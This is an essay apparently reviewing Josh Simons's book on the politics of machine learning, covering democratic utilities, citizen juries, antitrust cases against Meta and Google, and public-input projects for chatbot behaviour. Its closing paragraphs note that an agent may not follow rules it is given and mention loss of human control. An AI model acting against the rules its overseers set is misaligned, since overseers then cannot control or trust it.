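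Simons and Ghosh make this tradition sound more settled than it was. Among the rulings that relied on *Munn*, they include Justice John Marshall Harlan's argument that the law could regulate places of public amusement. But Harlan was the lone dissenter in that case, the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883. The other eight justices struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in such places.

The last step in Simons's argument distinguishes Facebook from a railway. Almost everyone agrees that a railway should carry people safely at a fair price, so a regulator can check that it does, but citizens don't agree on how to run public debate. According to Hu's review in Boston Review, Simons thinks that letting state-appointed regulators decide this would itself threaten political equality. He wants citizens to help design the systems, and calls companies governed in this way democratic utilities.

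### Four obligations

Simons and Ghosh propose four kinds of obligation, all of which would probably need an act of Congress.

The companies would first have to respect public values, including equal access, non-discrimination, safety and privacy. They could choose their own technical methods but would have to explain them. They could no longer use a model that steers women towards lower-paid jobs.

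Simons and Ghosh call the second obligation targeted transparency, because different people need different information. Citizens would get a plain account of the principles behind a ranking and statistics about its effects. Regulators could demand a model's training data, its inputs and the outcome it predicts, while approved researchers would get anonymised data. Companies would not have to publish their source code. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives approved researchers a similar right to data from the largest platforms.

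Third, firewalls would separate the staff who decide how public debate works on the site from the staff who sell advertising, much as newspapers try to separate editors from the advertising department. Simons and Ghosh concede in a note that people have good reason to doubt how well this works at newspapers.

They consider the fourth obligation, democratic governance, the most important. Citizen juries would help design the models that moderate content and could vote on changes to the rules. If a majority rejected a change, the company would have to make another proposal. Larger juries would study harder questions, such as political advertising, and reach interim judgements that later juries could revise. Companies would also hold monthly mini-publics, in which citizens deliberate on one issue, with an agenda agreed between regulators and executives.

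It is unclear how much power the juries would have. In one note a jury can block a new rule, but in the next, companies "could be left to explore how best to implement" what a jury recommends. A company that dislikes a recommendation could use that freedom to weaken it.

The book keeps these reforms and gives them a deeper justification. In 2020 Simons and Ghosh appealed mainly to American constitutional history and the Progressives, whereas the book bases the case on political equality, the same ideal that supports the AI Equality Act. Simons also adds a new regulator and puts more emphasis on revising decisions over time. In a passage Hu quotes, he writes that what matters is how citizens can question and change the values a tool favours, not which values it favours "at any given moment".

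### Citizens' panels in practice

Facebook has tried giving users a say, with discouraging results. From 2009 it let them vote on changes to its policies, but a vote was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on a plan that would, among other things, abolish the voting system. About 88% opposed it, but Facebook went ahead because fewer than 0.1% of users had voted.

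A mini-public avoids the turnout problem because it needs a representative sample rather than a mass vote. In 2022 Meta and Stanford University held a forum on bullying in virtual reality with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries, and Meta has since held others on chatbots. This shows that deliberation is possible on a large scale. But the 2022 forum dealt with a minor product rather than the news feed, and its results were only advisory, so Meta kept the power that Simons wants citizens to share.

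Aytac finds the citizen councils in the 2020 paper too briefly described and proposes boards of randomly chosen citizens inside the companies. They would hear competing experts argue and make binding decisions about ranking. Lobbyists cannot easily influence a lottery, and members could not seek re-election, so they would have less reason than politicians to serve powerful interests. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving mini-publics such authority because voters cannot remove their members. This is a serious drawback, but voters cannot remove Mark Zuckerberg either, and a binding board would at least have to give its reasons in public and replace its members regularly.

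### Does the argument need a monopoly?

Simons and Ghosh take no firm position on whether Facebook and Google are natural monopolies, and say their case does not depend on it. Ghosh was less careful when the two discussed the paper that October in CJR's *Can we make Facebook and Google "democratic utilities"?* (2020). He said the first question was whether Facebook was powerful enough to be a monopoly, and that it was. Parts of the book also suggest that the companies are monopolies. Klikauer quotes Simons as writing that their power is "subject to neither meaningful economic competition nor effective democratic oversight".

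American courts have since ruled on the competition half of that sentence, with different results for the two companies. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta had an illegal monopoly in personal social networking, largely because Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The commission had challenged Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In October 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case, as MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported. The US Chamber of Commerce has urged the court not to, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

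One judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and another found in April 2025 that it had done the same in parts of online advertising. In September 2025 the judge in the search case restricted Google's exclusive deals and told it to share some data with rivals, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides have appealed, and they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

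If Simons's argument requires a monopoly, the Meta ruling seriously weakens it. Otherwise it survives but covers more companies. TikTok also ranks political videos for a vast audience, and it's hard to see why Facebook should be a democratic utility if TikTok is not. Simons can't use *Munn* to avoid the monopoly question entirely, because the court relied partly on the near-monopoly of nine firms that controlled Chicago's grain warehouses and agreed their prices with one another.

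The rulings also partly support Simons's argument. The search remedy may bring Google more rivals, but it leaves Google to decide how to rank its results, which is the gap he sees in antitrust. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports Meta's defense that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's. These figures support Meta's claim that it competes with TikTok, but they also suggest that what people see depends less on whom they know and more on what Meta's models select. Meta's power over public debate may therefore have grown even as the case that it is a monopolist weakened. Simons would do better to define infrastructural power by how many people depend on a ranking, and to drop the references to monopoly.

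### Can the reforms overcome the profit motive?

Hu accepts Simons's account of infrastructural power but doubts that firewalls and citizens' assemblies can put democracy ahead of capitalism. She thinks he mentions that aim only casually, although profit drives the companies' designs and frustrates attempts to regulate them. Klikauer makes a similar complaint from further left, teasing Simons for discovering monopolies some 160 years after Marx and for the liberal faith that regulation will fix capitalism. But Klikauer offers no alternative and ends by calling the utility proposal sensible.

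Hu's doubt is well founded in the case of firewalls. Advertising brought in more than 98% of Facebook's revenue, by Simons and Ghosh's own figures. A firewall could stop a sales manager from giving orders to the team that designs the feed, but both would still work for a company that earns more when people keep scrolling.

The legal scholars K. Sabeel Rahman and Zephyr Teachout go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They would treat the platforms as utilities and ban them from making money from targeted adverts. They ask readers to imagine a library funded this way, which would track the pages people read, put the most inflammatory books at the front and try to keep everyone inside as long as possible. Their ban would do more than a firewall to remove the reason for surveillance, but platforms would still have a reason to hold people's attention, since untargeted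 adverts also earn more when more people see them. Subscriptions would weaken that incentive, but they would shut out people who cannot pay, which fits badly with political equality.

### Would utilities give the state power over speech?

In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argues against state-run social media. He says governments could use it for surveillance and propaganda, and the First Amendment would prevent them from removing much of the abuse that companies now remove. He thinks privately owned utilities would face the same free-speech problems if the law barred them from discriminating when they moderate content.

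Balkin also finds the comparison with water and electricity weak. Governments regulate those industries to control prices and guarantee supply, but social media is already free and available to nearly everyone. Worse, turning today's largest companies into utilities might mean accepting that there will only ever be a few of them. He would rather have many companies with different rules, and would rely on competition law, privacy law and changes to the companies' legal immunity for what users post.

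Simons has a fair answer to the comparison, since he wants utility law for accountability rather than cheap service. He and Ghosh also reject "top-down requirements" from federal agencies about how public debate should work. Citizens' juries are meant to keep such decisions away from politicians and executives. Aytac shares that aim, and compares a government that controls the feed to a defendant who picks his own jury. But Simons and Ghosh let federal regulators help set the agenda for mini-publics, which gives an administration a way to steer them. An independent body, or the citizens themselves, could set the agenda instead.

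American constitutional law is a harder obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show, and in what order, as expression protected by the First Amendment. The justices left open whether this covers feeds that only follow users' behaviour. A duty to publish statistics would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a law that forced Facebook to rank posts as a jury had decided. Advisory juries would avoid the problem, but Meta could ignore their recommendations.

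## Where does the book stand in the literature on AI ethics, and does it apply to today's AI?

Simons starts from the idea that people favour some interests over others when they design a technology, and his case for governing Facebook and Google depends on it. The political theorist Langdon Winner had already argued this about machines in general in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers had developed and only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had gone. The machine suited big growers, as did much of the university's other research, but Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers.

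Machine learning fits this argument better than the harvester does. The builders of a predictive tool have to specify what it should predict, so a critic can find that choice and dispute it. With the harvester, nobody had to specify how many farms should survive.

### What Simons takes from earlier critics

By 2023 the dangers of predictive algorithms were well known, which Hu, in Boston Review, credits to Safiya Noble, Cathy O'Neil, Virginia Eubanks and Ruha Benjamin. Noble had shown that Google searches for "black girls" returned pornography. Simons shares their view that technical decisions can entrench inequality, but he is more hopeful. Hu thinks their work helped to reinforce a deep scepticism about the technology itself, whereas Simons expects arguments about design to "reanimate democracy". Hu traces his optimism to the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a task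 that citizens never finish.

The book's closest forerunner is probably *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018), in which Green called for "a political theory of data science" some years before Simons offered one for machine learning. Green answers data scientists who say they are just engineers or that taking political positions isn't their job. He argues that trying to stay out of politics amounts to supporting the status quo. He also doubts that codes of ethics help much, citing a small experiment in which reading their profession's ethics code did not change how software engineers behaved.

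Green mainly wants data scientists to recognise the politics of their work and learn to work with the communities it affects. Simons would rely on legal duties and citizens' panels. His approach seems sounder, because a data scientist with admirable politics would still be deciding for everyone else. But Green raises a problem that the AI Equality Act does not solve. Even a perfectly accurate and fair risk score for defendants can make an unjust practice look legitimate and delay larger reforms. A court could carry out an equality assessment of its bail tool every year and never ask whether it jails too many people before trial.

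### One ideal for two debates

Political philosophers were late to study AI. In *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI*, Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar (2022) found "relatively little work" from their own field and urged colleagues to learn the computer science. Their paper introduced a special journal issue whose two groups of papers cover the debates that Simons joins, one on fairness in algorithmic decisions and the other on the power that AI gives to employers, platforms and states.

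Some of the papers make arguments close to Simons's. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach warn against trusting an algorithm to treat like cases alike in an unjust society, because injustice affects which cases look alike. They want officials to suspend judgment and gather more information. Simons starts from the same principle but would place a duty on the institution. Thomas Christiano argues that AI-powered communication threatens political equality because some citizens are easier to manipulate than others.

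Others had applied political equality to online communication before Simons, and Noble had already studied racism on one of his two platforms. His own contribution seems to be using a single ideal to judge both a lender's scoring model and Facebook's control of its feed. The job adverts are his best evidence that the debates belong together, because a model that determines who sees a job advert both ranks content and distributes opportunities.

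The remedies fit together less well. The AI Equality Act sets a goal for institutions, while democratic utilities let citizens choose many of the goals, and citizens might vote for a ranking that makes a minority less visible. Simons could reply that the companies' duty not to discriminate would limit what a jury may choose. A regulator or a court would probably then have to decide when a jury had crossed that limit.

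### What reviewers made of it

Benjamin Gregg reviewed the book for The Review of Politics in *Josh Simons* (2024), and Roel Boumans (2024) and Christina Neumayer reviewed it for communication journals.

Jake Stone, in the European Journal of Political Theory (2025), compares Simons's book with Mathias Risse's *Political Theory of the Digital Age*. Risse covers a wide range of questions about AI and tries to update liberal egalitarian thought for the digital century. He proposes a fourth generation of human rights concerned with knowledge, according to another review, *Mathias Risse*. Simons limits himself to ranking and automated decisions, and starts from their economic, legal and technical details. Stone finds both books valuable but prefers Simons's approach if philosophy is to guide how people use the technology.

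The job adverts show the advantage of that approach. Simons and Frankel described a particular model and a particular legal obstacle, so later experiments and settlements could show where they were right and where they had exaggerated. A general right to knowledge is harder to check. But detailed accounts also date quickly. Stone's article, which PhilPeople lists as *The Political Philosophy of Machine Learning for the Here and Now*, came out after chatbots had changed what current AI was like.

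Klikauer is less impressed with the book as theory. He writes that Simons announces a political theory of machine learning but never fully develops it, and that he retells too many familiar cases. Hu credits Simons with a "substantial theory". The two reviewers may disagree because they expect different things from a theory. Simons has a worked-out thesis about why prediction is political, but he denies that political equality can be applied in one general way, so readers who want a theory that decides hard cases will be disappointed. Klikauer is less reliable on the chapters about platforms, because he summarises the proposal as state regulation and omits the role Simons wants citizens to have in designing the systems.

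### Do chatbots favour some values over others?

The book came out in early 2023, too soon to cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. Simons wrote about models that score people or rank posts. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that hold conversations, write text and code, and carry out whole tasks on a computer as agents. What follows therefore extends his argument beyond what he wrote.

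Simons's claim that design choices favour some interests and values applies easily to chatbots. A chatbot begins as a model that predicts the next word in a large collection of text. Its developer then trains it further, often by asking people to compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. Suppose 60% of these raters prefer an answer about rent control that stresses housing shortages, and 40% prefer one that stresses tenants' security. A model trained only to win the most approval will give the first answer nearly every time. A Facebook feed can show both views, but a chatbot usually writes a single reply. The choice of raters and the rule for combining their opinions may therefore matter even more than the weights used to rank a feed.

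Deciding when a chatbot should refuse resembles setting the bail threshold, because someone has to weigh preventing harm against helping people who have good reasons to ask. Making a chatbot stricter about drug doses will turn away more people who mean harm, but also more nurses and worried parents.

Simons's hope that machine learning will bring disagreements into the open is harder to apply to language models. The ACLU could delete the probation data from the Allegheny model and run it again, but a language model has no separate variable to delete. But Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents in plain English about how their models should behave. People can argue about these documents without knowing statistics, though they need tests to find out whether the models follow them.

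The AI Equality Act would apply most directly where an institution uses a chatbot to make decisions, such as which job applicants to shortlist. Simons would put the duty on the institution. But an employer who rents access to a model cannot inspect its training data, and the developer may not know what the employer is using it for, so the duty would have to cover both employer and developer.

In one of the papers that Zimmermann and colleagues introduce, Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary criteria do harm when many institutions adopt the same ones and shut the same people out everywhere. An arbitrary decision does not, in their view, in itself wrong the person who loses out. If hundreds of employers used one general-purpose model to shortlist applicants, a single quirk in the model could exclude the same people from all of those jobs.

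### Does public life depend on one chatbot company?

Infrastructural power is harder to find in chatbots. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer competing ones, and a user who dislikes one can switch to another. Conversations with chatbots are also mostly private, whereas Facebook's users talk to one another. Even so, if millions of people ask a few models the same political question and get similar answers, the companies behind those models influence public debate even though they don't host it.

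Google is the clearest case, because it puts AI-written answers above its search results, where they reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. A judge has found that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google now summarises other people's pages as well as ranking them, and a site that the summary leaves out may lose readers.

Much of the British debate treats feeds and chatbots as one problem. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) examined the riots after the Southport murders of July 2024, when false claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online. People had used generative AI to make misleading posts, and ranking algorithms seem to have amplified some calls to violence. The MPs wanted companies to open both technologies to public authorities and independent researchers, which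 is close to Simons's targeted transparency. They also wrote that neither governments nor companies should be "arbiters of truth". But they proposed individual control for users, such as a right to reset the data behind their recommendations, whereas Simons wants citizens to have a collective say.

Others would go beyond regulation. In a Commons debate recorded in Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI*, the Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan said the public should have a stake in AI's development, as in a socialist approach to energy or water. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the United States should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. They write that both companies' founders feared what commercial pressure would do to AI and then gave in to it. Public ownership would partly address Hu's doubts about profit, but it would also give officials the control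 over public debate that Simons wants to keep from them.

### Asking the public how a model should behave

Two AI companies have tried something like Simons's citizen panels. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software divided the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept statements that had support in both. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on a standard test covering nine social categories, including age and disability, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

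The rule for choosing statements was a political decision. It excluded a proposal that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, because the two groups disagreed about it. Political equality can require such priority, so a search for consensus may filter out what Simons most wants citizens to debate. Anthropic also kept the final say. It later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution of its Claude models, but it had no obligation to do so.

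In August 2025, OpenAI reported a similar project called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to contested questions, and the company compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Their views largely matched the document. OpenAI changed it to reflect some of the disagreements, but rejected the participants' preference for allowing more political content tailored to individuals because it feared targeting on a mass scale. That decision may protect political equality better than following their preference would have, which is awkward for Simons because he puts the process for revising values ahead of the values themselves.

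The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, objects that OpenAI's proposals for public input bind the company only if it chooses to be bound. He adds that real democracy involves people struggling over power and resources, and that this struggle can at most be moderated, not replaced with disinterested debate. This is a fair criticism of mini-publics too. A jury that could block a new rule would at least have something to bargain with, unlike the participants in these two exercises.

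### Simons as a minister

In government, Simons worked on a different kind of infrastructure, Britain's planned digital identity scheme. In a speech recorded by TheyWorkForYou, he called it "the infrastructure that we need for the foundation of the British state". In January 2026 he told MPs that a consultation would go around the country to build consensus on the design, according to Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Simons*. But he also said in written answers that digital checks would be mandatory and that the government would consult on the "technical detail". By his book's argument, such details involve a good deal of politics, so the consultation could matter even though he had presented the decision to have checks as settled.

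After he left office, the government announced a people's panel of more than 100 citizens on the scheme, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID* (2026). The UK government's *Oversight Group for People's Panel on Digital ID Terms of Reference* states that members are to "influence and inform design choices". The panel is a mini-public on the state's own infrastructure, but its role is advisory.

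Simons also told MPs that good data would matter even more in an age of AI, and quoted a saying from his time in the industry, "garbage in, garbage out". In the book, he goes further and argues that even accurate records of an unequal society can produce unjust predictions.

### Risks the book does not address

Simons does not discuss the use of AI to build biological weapons or attack computer networks, the loss of human control over advanced systems, mass unemployment, or whether AI systems could have moral claims of their own. *AI and Political Theory*, a survey chapter from May 2026, covers AI rights as well as Simons's two main subjects, justice and democracy.

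Simons's proposals would need large additions to cover the worst of these risks. When an MP asked about warnings that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear or biological threats, a minister pointed to existing rules on AI "at the point of use" and new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. The AI Equality Act also focuses on use. An assessment of how a model affects different groups could easily miss that the model can help someone design a pathogen, and a dangerous model may do harm before any institution adopts it.

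Simons also assumes that institutions largely get the behaviour they design for, apart from errors and side effects that they can monitor. But developers cannot yet reliably make general-purpose models follow the rules they are given. Even if a citizens' jury agreed on how an agent should behave, the agent could still do something else. Regulators would need engineers to test and contain the system, as well as citizens to decide what it is for.
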